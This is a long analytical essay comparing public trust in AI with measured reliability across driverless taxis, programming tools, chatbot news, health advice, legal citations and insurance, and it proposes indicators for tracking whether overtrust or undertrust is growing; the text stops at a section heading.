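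Jordan (2014), in *British people trust Wikipedia more than the news*, reports that 64% of respondents to a British YouGov poll in August 2014 trusted people who write Wikipedia entries at least "a fair amount" to tell the truth. The figure was 61% for BBC journalists, 45% for journalists on "upmarket" newspapers and 13% for those on red-top tabloids. The title is fair for newspapers but not for the BBC, because a three-point difference is too small to be meaningful. According to a note in The Independent, YouGov had asked about journalists earlier, in October 2013.

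These questions concern honesty, which is a form of moral trust. YouGov also asked about the accuracy of Wikipedia and Britannica:

| Trust in the accuracy of | A great deal or a fair amount | A great deal |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopædia Britannica | 83% | 38% |
| Wikipedia | 67% | 7% |

The British public trusted Britannica more than Wikipedia, and Nature's reviewers also found Britannica more accurate. But people were five times as likely to have a great deal of trust in Britannica, which seems out of proportion to the difference between its three inaccuracies per article and Wikipedia's four. They may have undertrusted Wikipedia relative to Britannica. They may also have been thinking of subjects that Nature didn't test, or of the risk that someone had recently vandalised a page. Without people's expected success rates, we can't know how far their trust in either encyclopaedia was from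 its actual reliability.

Some of this trust must have come from reputation rather than experience. Only 52% of British people had used Wikipedia for research, so at least 15% trusted its accuracy without having done so. Britannica's longer-established reputation probably helped it even more.

Teachers' warnings may have lowered people's stated opinion of Wikipedia more than their use of it. International Business Times's report on YouGov's poll describes Wikipedia as "demonized by educators". A pupil who isn't allowed to cite Wikipedia can still read it first and cite something else, which would make reliance on it harder to see. In the poll, 5% of adults and 9% of those under 40 admitted to copying its text into academic or professional work without naming the source. Jordan's article doesn't compare people whose teachers had warned them with people whose teachers hadn't, so it can't show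 whether the warnings worked. The rate of copying may be higher among younger people simply because Wikipedia existed when they were at school.

### What moved trust, and how fast

Most users already trusted search engines when Pew surveyed them in 2004. They probably trusted the ranking too much in some cases, since students clicked worse links when they were ranked higher and many users didn't know that websites compete to influence the ranking. It is unknown whether users also trusted the information itself too much.

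Wikipedia, by contrast, seems to have been undertrusted at first, at least by its critics. Nature wrote that its result "might seem surprising", and the worldwide coverage suggests that editors expected their readers to be surprised too. That is weak evidence of undertrust among the public, who may never have shared McHenry's doubts. By 2014, thirteen years after Wikipedia's launch, two-thirds of British people trusted its accuracy. A single poll can't show whether trust reached that level gradually or within a couple of years.

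The Pew surveys offer a better test of whether familiarity builds trust. Between 2004 and 2012, searchers gained eight years of experience, and many more of them came to search every day. In 2012, 55% said that the quality of information had improved, and only 4% said that it had declined. Yet searchers were no more likely than in 2004 to call search engines fair. Their confidence in their own search skills did rise, by eight points. Perhaps people credit their own skill when a better search engine gives them better results. Trust in the accuracy of results may have risen as well, but there is no 2004 figure for comparison.

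Visible corrections may also affect trust. A Wikipedia reader can correct a mistake and see in the page's history how others have changed it, whereas a searcher can't see which pages the engine left out. Seeing corrections might reassure readers that someone is checking the article, or it might lower their trust by showing how many mistakes there were. Researchers could test this by giving a random half of readers a short summary of an article's recent corrections, then asking both halves how many of its statements they expect to be true. Comparing polls about Wikipedia with polls about Google can't answer the question, because the two products differ in too many other ways.

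Politics may now affect trust in Wikipedia more than any of these. Reason's *Can You Trust Wikipedia?* (2026) quotes Elon Musk, who launched an AI-based rival called Grokipedia, describing Wikipedia as an "extension of legacy media propaganda". Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger says the Left has come to dominate the site. Their complaint is mainly about bias, which an error count like Nature's would largely miss because an article can be slanted without containing a false statement. If trust in Wikipedia falls among Republicans, pollsters would need to ask about accuracy and bias separately to tell whether Republicans expect more errors.

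It is also becoming harder to know who relies on Wikipedia. Pew Research Center notes that Wikipedia is one of the top sources in Google's results and that developers use it to train large language models. People who say they never trust Wikipedia may therefore read its contents every day in chatbot answers.

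## The gap today in driving, programming, news and health

Americans probably trust driverless taxis too little, and people who ask chatbots for medical advice probably expect too much from the conversation. The evidence on programming and news is weaker. For all four uses, we have to infer whether people trust AI too much or too little, because pollsters have mostly asked about fear, comfort or confidence instead of how often people expect AI to succeed.

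| Use | Likely sign | Likely direction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | Undertrust | Wider than in 2019 | Moderate |
| Programming | Overtrust in early 2025, now unclear | Narrowing | Low |
| News from chatbots | Overtrust among users | Unclear | Low |
| Health advice from chatbots | Overtrust among users | Unclear | Moderate |

### Driving

AAA, an American motoring organisation, regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Fortune (2017), Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018), Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* and F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) report the shares of drivers who said they were afraid. Kelley Blue Book reports the shares who would trust one.

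| AAA survey | Afraid | Would trust |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| Late 2017 | 63% | |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | |
| 2022 | 55% | 15% |
| 2023 | 68% | |
| 2024 | 66% | 9% |
| 2025 | 61% | 13% |

Fear rose by ten points between late 2017 and spring 2018. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and the crash was in the news for weeks. The 13-point rise between 2022 and 2023 has no equally obvious cause.

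Drivers in this survey could stop being afraid of the cars without coming to trust them, because they could also be unsure, as InsideEVs reports 26% were in 2025. The rise in trust from 9% to 13% is close to the smallest change detectable with a sample of 888 people.

AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) is a better guide to the trend because it draws on a yearly survey whose questions stayed the same. Comfort with robotaxis and privately owned self-driving cars fell over those six years, while comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose. Malfunction was the most common worry at every level of automation. The analysis covers only licensed drivers with at least some familiarity with vehicle automation, so ignorance of the technology can't fully explain the results.

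Two large surveys from early 2026 found that similar shares of Americans are comfortable with riding in driverless cars. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 23% of adults told Pew Research Center they would be at least somewhat comfortable riding in one, and 71% said they would not. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 adults and found that 25% would be comfortable riding alone, but only 16% would be comfortable sharing the ride with strangers. Since the car drives the same way in both cases, answers about comfort reflect more than expected safety.

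Among people who had ridden in a self-driving car, 72% told Batur and Pendyala they would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of people who hadn't. As with AI chatbots, this may be because braver people are more likely to try it. Only about 7% of adults in the survey had taken a ride, so national polls would move slowly even if every new passenger became as comfortable as the existing ones. Doubling that 7% would raise the share of all adults comfortable riding alone from 25% to about 28%. Even in Los Angeles County, where Waymo carries paying passengers, *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of 1,280 residents had recently used a driverless taxi and that most doubted their safety.

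The main evidence on the safety of driverless cars comes from Waymo, the company that runs most of them. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Waymo safety researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues explained how they make this kind of comparison in a 2025 paper covering the first 56.7 million miles. They count the crashes Waymo has to report to the federal government, including those another driver caused, and divide by the miles the cars drove with nobody at the wheel. They calculate the human rate from police records in the same cities and adjust it for where Waymo's cars drive, because a mile in a busy city centre is riskier than a mile in a quiet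 suburb. They also raise the human rate to allow for crashes not reported to the police, since a US government study estimated that 32% of injury crashes go unreported.

Most of Waymo's result would remain without the adjustment for unreported human crashes, which is the obvious place for a reasonable sceptic to look for bias in a company's assessment of its own safety. If 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, the adjustment multiplies the police figure by 1 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.47. Assuming Waymo used the same adjustment in 2026, removing it would raise Waymo's injury crash rate from 18% of the human rate to 26%, which is still 74% fewer injury crashes.

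Two other limits matter more. The human drivers in the comparison include people who were drunk, exhausted or texting, so the analysis doesn't show that a robotaxi is safer than a sober and careful driver. It also covers too few miles to show much about deaths. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million vehicle miles, so 270 million miles of average human driving would lead to only about three deaths, and a difference of one or two could be chance.

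In driving, measuring the trust gap as a difference between success rates can also make a large misjudgment look small. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and robotaxis have 82% fewer. A five-mile ride would then pass without an injury crash 99.998% of the time with a human driver and 99.9996% of the time in a robotaxi. A passenger who thinks the two are equally dangerous has a trust gap of less than two thousandths of a percentage point, yet she overestimates the robotaxi's crash rate more than fivefold. When failures are this rare, pollsters should ask people to compare failure rates ("Would a driverless taxi have more injury crashes than a human driver, fewer, or about the same?"), since hardly anyone can tell 99.998% from 99.9996%.

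The closest question is in Batur and Pendyala's survey, where only about one in five Americans trusted AI-powered transport to be more reliable. Some of the others had no opinion, but if Waymo's analysis is even roughly right, a large part of the public is too pessimistic about its cars. Comfort fell between 2019 and 2025 while the safety record accumulated, so undertrust has probably grown.

On 11 November 2026, according to Fortune, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept running its cars on city streets. Carscoops reported that by the end of the month Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have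 a fix.

None of this would have lowered the 82%, which counts injuries and uses data that end in June. But it is a good reason not to apply the figure to freeways, where Waymo has driven far fewer miles than on city streets. It also shows that cars running the same software can make the same mistake at the same roadworks, whereas human drivers usually get confused one at a time. An average crash rate hides this kind of failure. Passengers may worry that a bad update could affect a whole fleet, and 270 million miles of mostly ordinary driving can't rule that out.

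It isn't clear how these incidents affected trust. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal*, which predates the freeway ban, reports that Americans' impression of the company declined in 2026 even as more of them considered using it. Forecasting demand from the company's image alone would have given the wrong direction.

Some Americans also trust driver support systems too much, though these systems need a driver who watches the road. Automotive Fleet reports that AAA found in 2023 that 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot or ProPILOT to drive the car without any supervision. The public can therefore have too little trust in driverless cars and too much in driver support systems, and a question about "self-driving cars" will blend the two attitudes.

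### Programming

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that the share who trusted the accuracy of AI tools fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. According to ADTmag (2026), 46% actively distrusted their accuracy in 2025 and 3% trusted it highly.

The fall in trust is less certain than it looks. Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) says that the 2025 survey introduced a neutral option, which would draw people away from both mild trust and mild distrust. Among students, moderate or high trust fell from 49% to 37%, but high trust rose from 4% to 6%, so the whole fall was in the share who trusted AI "somewhat". The company has also published more than one figure for the same year. ADTmag reports a different fall, from 40% to 29%, and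 the 2026 results put the previous year's trust at 31%.

In 2026 the question changed again. Stack Overflow (2026) asked how much developers trusted the output of AI tools as part of their work, and 14,304 people chose from a new set of answers:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
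| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow's 2026 total of 87% isn't evidence that trust has risen from 31%, though Stack Overflow describes it as a huge increase. The total combines every answer that expresses some trust, including trust only when the output is easy to verify. A developer who "somewhat distrusted" AI's accuracy in 2025 could truthfully choose that answer in 2026, because she would be trusting her own check. Counting only the people who trust AI for many tasks gives 23%, and counting only those who trust it with important decisions gives 7%. A forecaster can start a new series with the 2026 results but can't add them to the old one.

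The sample may be changing too. Our World in Data warns that the respondents aren't a random sample of developers, because frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 64% of people now visit less for simple questions, and survey responses fell from about 49,000 in 2025 to 31,000. If the developers who left are the ones who get good answers from AI, the survey would increasingly understate trust.

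Programmers rely on AI heavily and selectively, whatever they say about trust. Among those who use coding assistants or agents, 73% use them every day. They mostly use AI to write code in areas they already know (67%) and to find bugs (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair systems that customers depend on. So developers are choosing jobs where they would notice a mistake or a test would catch it. This probably makes AI more reliable in use than it would be on a random selection of programming work. It also means that people with little general trust in AI can use it all day without being inconsistent.

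Naam's estimate of the tools' reliability in everyday work at OpenAI is much lower than the benchmark results. If that estimate is right, someone who expects an agent to complete an hour's work successfully four times in five, as it does on the benchmark, is far too optimistic about everyday work.

The best direct comparison of belief and fact in programming is about speed. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran a randomised trial for METR in early 2025, with 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%.

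For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to take 76 minutes with it. They took 119, and afterwards thought they had taken 80. Although they were experts who had just done the work, they believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. This isn't strictly a trust gap, because the study compares times instead of success rates, but it shows that people can use a tool for weeks without learning how much it helps them. Developers can see whether a program runs, but not how long the same task would have taken them without AI.

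The trial was small, the developers knew their code unusually well, and the tools are now long out of date. METR started a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, though both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR thought the estimates probably understated the time saved, because many developers left out tasks they were unwilling to do without AI, and AI was likely to help most with those tasks. METR concluded that the design no longer worked well and had to change.

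If developers still believed that AI saved them 20% of their time, the follow-up figures would mean they overestimated the savings by between 2 and 16 points, down from about 40 in the first trial. The gap would have narrowed because the technology improved while developers' beliefs stayed the same. It is harder to say whether developers also overestimate how often AI's code is correct. In 2025, 46% distrusted its accuracy, so many may now expect too little of it on short, well-specified jobs. They may still expect too much on long or unfamiliar jobs, where checking is slow.

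### News

Few people use chatbots for news, but the number is growing. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), part of its yearly international survey, reports that 10% of people do so every week, up from 7% in 2025. Pew's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of Americans got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier, and that 65% never did.

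In the Reuters Institute's survey, 20% of respondents trusted news from AI chatbots, while 37% trusted most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news was higher among chatbot users (44%) than among non-users (17%). For these figures to be consistent, users must have made up roughly a tenth of the sample, so the overall 20% mostly reflects the opinions of people who don't get news this way. The 44% is the more relevant figure for the trust gap because users are the people whom chatbot news could mislead.

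The survey also asked how often people click through to the original news source. Only 4% of respondents said they always or often do so from AI, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. The 4% makes reliance on unchecked answers look heavier than it is, because it is a share of all respondents, and only 9% of them used chatbots for news. Among those users, the share is about 44%, or between 37% and 53% allowing for rounding. As with Google's summaries, people may well exaggerate how often they click. Users who do click through from chatbots were more likely than users of search or social media to say they wanted to verify the story, as one would hope of people who know the tool makes mistakes.

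People have reason to check AI assistants' answers about the news. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the largest audit of its kind. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and assessed about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common failure: 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, far more than any other assistant.

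The 44% of users who trust chatbot news can't be compared with the 55% of answers without a significant problem, because the first is a share of people and the second a share of answers. The result also depends a good deal on which kind of failure is counted. A reader who only wants to know who won an election cares about the 20% figure for accuracy, while one who wants to know which newspaper reported it cares about the 31% figure for sourcing.

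The auditors had an interest in the result, since public broadcasters compete with chatbots for the same audience and object to seeing their work misattributed. They also tested models from spring 2025, which their makers have since replaced. A more recent test, reported in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026), was more favorable to chatbots. The American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, to write questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

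NPR's questions were traps, so the test measures resistance to propaganda and is only weak evidence of accuracy on the ordinary questions in the European audit, such as who holds an office or what a court decided. The difference between chatbots and summaries is still worrying. People choose to open a chatbot, but Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 77% of American adults come across the summaries at least sometimes. If NPR's result holds for other kinds of question, the summaries are less reliable than the chatbots and reach by far the larger audience.

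Users notice some of the errors. Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information there at least sometimes. This is the share of users who report errors, not the share of answers that contain them, but a rough calculation can relate the two. If a chatbot made a major error in 20% of its answers, as in the European audit, someone who asked ten questions would have an 89% chance of receiving at least one. The 57% would then look low, and many users would be missing mistakes. If newer models make such errors in only 5% of answers, the chance over ten questions is 40%, and 57% is about what one would expect if people asked a few more questions. Some of the reported inaccuracies will also be true statements that the reader disliked.

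Regular users probably overtrusted chatbot news in 2025, especially its sources. This judgement rests mainly on the high error rates found in audits, because nobody asked users what share of answers they expected to be right. Non-users could easily be undertrusting it, at least compared with a search engine. It is unclear whether the gap has grown or shrunk since then, because the broadcasters' audit and NPR's test used questions too different to show how much chatbots have improved, and the Reuters Institute's figures cover trust in only one year.

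### Health

In a June 2026 KFF survey, 29% of Americans used AI tools for health information and advice at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024, according to KSYL's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, a radio station's copy of an ABC News story. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that the biggest increases came from first-time users and people aged 45 and over. It also found slightly higher trust among people without regular access to care. They may have the most to gain from free advice, but they are also the least likely to have a doctor who could correct its mistakes.

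In KFF's survey, 56% of monthly users were confident that they could tell true health information from false when using chatbots. KFF found less confidence in 2024, but that result covered all adults, so the difference doesn't show that the public has become more confident. Confident people may simply be more likely to use chatbots.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) suggests that much of this confidence is misplaced. In this randomised study from the University of Oxford, 1,298 people in the UK received medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. They had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command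 R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the scenario directly | 95% | 56% |
| People using the same chatbots | Under 35% | Under 45% |

People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. They were also about 60 percentage points less accurate at naming a condition than the chatbot was on its own.

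In the transcripts, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 65% to 73% of the conversations, so between a third and a half of the loss happened before participants had a relevant condition to choose from. Participants often left out details that a doctor would have asked about, and the chatbots didn't always ask. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described similar symptoms of a bleed on the brain, and the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The rest of the loss happened when the chatbot mentioned the right condition, often beside several wrong ones, and participants didn't pick it out. Steyvers and colleagues found the same kind of failure of discrimination with trivia and exam questions.

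The sign of the trust gap therefore depends on whether the system being measured includes the patient. Suppose a woman expects a chatbot to lead her to a relevant condition 80% of the time. If a doctor typed in the details and read the reply, she would be undertrusting the chatbot by 15 percentage points. If she used it herself, she would be overtrusting it by at least 45. Only the second comparison matters to someone using a chatbot at home, but developers usually report accuracy under conditions closer to the first.

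The Oxford figures may not apply directly to 2026, because all three models are old and a newer one might ask better questions and suggest fewer distracting possibilities. The participants were also acting out written cases. Someone with real chest pain knows more about it than a written case can include and has a stronger reason to keep asking, although she may also be too frightened to describe it well. But the study's main finding doesn't depend on the models' medical knowledge, which was already enough for them to be right 95% of the time. More knowledge could add at most five points to that, so any large improvement would have to come from the conversation, which exam-style medical benchmarks don't test.

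So people who use chatbots for health advice probably overestimate the help they will get, even if they underestimate what the chatbots know. The number of people who use chatbots this way has certainly grown, but it is unclear whether the overtrust has too, because no one seems to have repeated the experiment with current models and a matching question about expectations.

### Why one figure for AI misleads

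Suppose a scandal lowered everyone's estimate of every AI system's reliability by five points. The estimates of people who use chatbots for medical advice would become more accurate, while those of people who already fear driverless taxis would become less accurate. A poll on "trust in AI" would record the same fall for both groups, so it couldn't show that the gap had narrowed for one and widened for the other.

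Averaging the gaps wouldn't solve the problem, since overtrust in one use would cancel undertrust in another. The analyst would also have to decide how much each use should count. Weighting by audience would produce an average that mostly reflects AI search summaries, which 77% of Americans see, and barely reflects driverless taxis, which 5% to 7% have tried. Driving and health would dominate the average if uses were weighted by the harm a mistake can do.

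## Indicators that the gap is widening or closing

Most evidence on the trust gap comes from one-off studies, which can suggest whether trust is above or below measured reliability but not whether the gap is widening or closing. To track that change, a forecaster needs indicators, meaning measurements repeated over time.

A good indicator meets five criteria. Its wording stays the same, because new answer options can make trust seem to jump, as in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey of programmers. It is tied to a task whose results can be scored. It comes out on a schedule, so that nobody can hold back an awkward result or run a survey only after a scandal. Companies with money at stake can't easily influence it. Finally, it helps show whether trust is above or below reliability, since a fall in trust alone isn't enough to establish whether the gap has narrowed.

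None of these eight indicators passes all five tests:

| Indicator | Source and frequency | Suggests overtrust | Suggests undertrust | Suggests convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected against measured accuracy | Survey plus scored answers to the same questions; no regular series yet | People expect more than the test finds | People expect less than the test finds | The difference shrinks towards zero |
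| Checking rates by stakes | Browsing records and experiments; occasional | People check risky answers as rarely as trivial ones | People redo even trivial, reliable work | Checking shifts towards risky or doubtful answers |
| Share of users who notice planted errors | Experiments; occasional | Users miss most errors but feel sure of the answers | Users reject many correct answers | Users catch more errors without rejecting more correct answers |
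| Court decisions on invented citations | Public database; continual | Cases rise faster than AI-assisted filings | No reading | Cases fall relative to AI-assisted filings, and subtler errors don't replace them |
| Incidents per unit of use | Crash records and audits; varies | The rate is higher than people think | The rate is lower than people think | People's estimates approach the rate |
| Insurers' terms for AI errors | Filings are continual; claims are rarely public | Claims exceed what insurers allowed for | Claims fall far below what insurers allowed for | Premiums settle near claims plus costs |
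| Difference between users and non-users | Polls that split results by use; several a year | Users expect more than the measured rate | Non-users expect less than the measured rate | Both groups approach the measured rate |
| Overrides at work | Company records; continual but rarely public | Staff accept most wrong outputs | Staff reject many right outputs | Overrides concentrate on wrong outputs |

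The first indicator has the best design, but nobody publishes it for the general public. Court filings and insurance provide plenty of recent data, but it is hard to interpret.

### Invented citations in court

People who argue a case in court have to cite earlier decisions, and chatbots sometimes invent these decisions. Anyone can look up whether a case exists, so a person who cites an invented one has almost certainly relied on a chatbot without checking.

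Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had reached 2,334 cases by late November. The count for 2026 fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The 2026 total of 1,390 still exceeds the 944 cases from all earlier years combined.

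The most recent counts are probably too low, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gives 712 at the end of December 2025, so he must have added about 230 of those 944 later, an increase of a third. If the count for the third quarter of 2026 also grows by a third, it will reach about 500 cases, and most or all of the decline since the first quarter could disappear.

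Counting cases by when Charlotin added them avoids this problem. His site listed 1,398 in early May, and Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 on 10 October.

| Period | New cases a day |
|---|---|
| Late December 2025 to early May 2026 | 5.4 |
| Early May to 10 October | 5.0 |
| 10 October to 23 November | 3.4 |

The slower pace this autumn suggests that the decline is real, unless Charlotin had less time to search. The decline may be recent, and it follows a steep rise. Vaquill AI counted 14 American cases involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. People representing themselves account for most of the database.

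Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline. He also told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". His remark is more persuasive because he has built a citation checker and would benefit if the problem were larger.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give some reason to doubt that models steadily get better at citing accurately. They gave the same 92 prompts for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations and found that about 25% of those from early GPT-3.5 models were invented or had the wrong case name. The rate dropped to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

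The documents averaged about 11 citations each. If each citation had an independent 6.57% chance of being invented, 53% of documents would contain at least one invented citation, compared with 13% at the lower rate. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and they cite less famous cases, which are harder to check. But Liu and colleagues didn't test any model newer than GPT-5.1, so Charlotin could still be right about 2026.

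The trust gap could narrow if models are inventing fewer cases or if people are checking more. It would be worrying if models were instead making different mistakes. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, points out that a free search will expose a case that doesn't exist, but only a careful read will expose a real case that doesn't support the argument. If models swapped the first kind of error for the second, Charlotin's count would fall while people went on trusting bad legal arguments. Charlotin labels each entry as fabricated, falsely quoted or misrepresented, so a forecaster can watch whether the share of misrepresented cases grows, though judges and opposing lawyers would miss some of those too.

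### What insurers will cover

Insurers lose money if they underestimate how often AI goes wrong and lose customers if they overestimate it, so in principle their terms should reflect a careful estimate of its reliability.

American insurers have moved quickly to exclude AI. Carrier Management (2026) describes three standard clauses from ISO, which writes policy wording that many insurers use. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Another removes only cover for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to finished products and completed work. State records of such exclusions rose from zero in mid-2025 to 4,078 by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). The count comes from Trades Coverage,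 which sells insurance to contractors and may gain if they worry about their cover.

These are records of forms that insurers have filed with state regulators. An insurer that files one form across the country could create dozens of records without adding the clause to any policy. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, names five large insurers that had filed exclusions by April, but the thousands in its title are filing records, not policies. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, written for insurance agents, explains that insurers often file a form to keep it in reserve. It also reports that seven insurers made over 60% of the AI exclusion filings early in the year. According to Carrier Management's July article, someone who helped write the ISO clauses didn't know how many insurers were adopting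 them.

Regulators' approvals are no better an indicator. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI damages. Big “I” gives an approval rate of just over 41% and a rejection rate below 1%, which would be consistent with many requests still being under review. By either account, regulators rarely refuse, and when they do, it is usually because the wording is vague or too broad.

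Insurers may also be excluding AI because they can't yet estimate its risks, rather than because they have seen it fail. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes the head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, on "very limited claim activity to date". A survey cited in Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* found that one in five insurance professionals had clients with AI-related losses. Both can be true, since each professional may have hundreds of clients and not every loss leads to a claim.

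Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are writing AI cover explicitly into their policies, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) describes one such addition, to an intellectual property policy. American and British firms can use the same chatbots, so differences in law and competition probably explain the contrast better than differences in reliability.

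Comparing claims with what insurers expected to pay would be more informative than counting exclusions. Suppose an insurer charges 1,000 firms £2,000 each to cover AI errors and sets aside £1.2 million of the £2 million for claims. Claims of £300,000 would mean the insurer had expected four times the actual losses and trusted AI too little, while claims of £2.4 million would mean it had trusted AI too much. Several years of these figures would show whether insurers' estimates were improving, but not whether the public's were. One expensive failure could also distort a year's results, because claims measure the cost of errors as well as their number.

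### False signals

Incident reports can increase even when a system's reliability stays the same. If an AI tool makes one serious error in every 10,000 uses, and people report one error in 20, ten million uses will produce 1,000 errors and 50 reports. If use then doubles and news coverage leads people to report one error in ten, there will be 200 reports. AI use is growing in law. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

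Dividing by use, as Waymo does when it reports crashes per mile, fixes part of this problem, but few other uses have such a clear denominator. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025. The 111 million include references from earlier years, so the 2025 rate must have been higher than 146,932 ÷ 111 million, or about one in 755. An audit doesn't depend on anyone complaining, so changes in reporting can't affect it. But the rate would double if twice as many scientists used AI to write references, even if the AI was no worse and the scientists were no more careless.

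Benchmarks give a different false signal when systems approach a perfect score. Suppose people expect a chatbot to be right 85% of the time and it scores 80% on a benchmark. Two years later they expect 90% and it scores 99%. On the benchmark, five points of overtrust have become nine points of undertrust. But if people now ask harder questions, and the chatbot gets only 75% of those right, overtrust in actual use has grown to 15 points. Researchers can reduce the problem by scoring a fresh sample of real requests every year. When they replace an old test, they should run it alongside the new one at least once, so they don't mistake the effect of the new test for a change in the gap.

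Trust in AI may also move with trust in institutions. Trust in news is a useful comparison because the Reuters Institute has measured it since 2015 and it also concerns information that people can't easily verify. University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* reports that trust in news fell to 37% in 2026, the lowest yet, in a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories. If trust in AI's answers fell by six points in a year and trust in news fell by five, a forecaster would have little reason to attribute the drop in AI trust to AI's accuracy.

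Trust in news fell in 29 of the 48 places and held steady or rose in the other 19. If general mistrust drives opinions of AI, trust in AI should fall mostly in those 29. It would perhaps fall furthest in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru, where trust in news dropped most. The Reuters Institute could test this by repeating its 2026 question about trust in news from chatbots.

One weakness of this comparison is that AI may itself be lowering trust in news. In a summer 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, 51% of Americans expected AI to harm the accuracy of online news and information over the next ten years, while 12% expected it to help. If fake images lead people to doubt both newspapers and chatbots, subtracting one trend from the other would hide a real effect of AI. A second comparison, such as with trust in doctors, would help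 show whether this was happening.

### How large a change has to be

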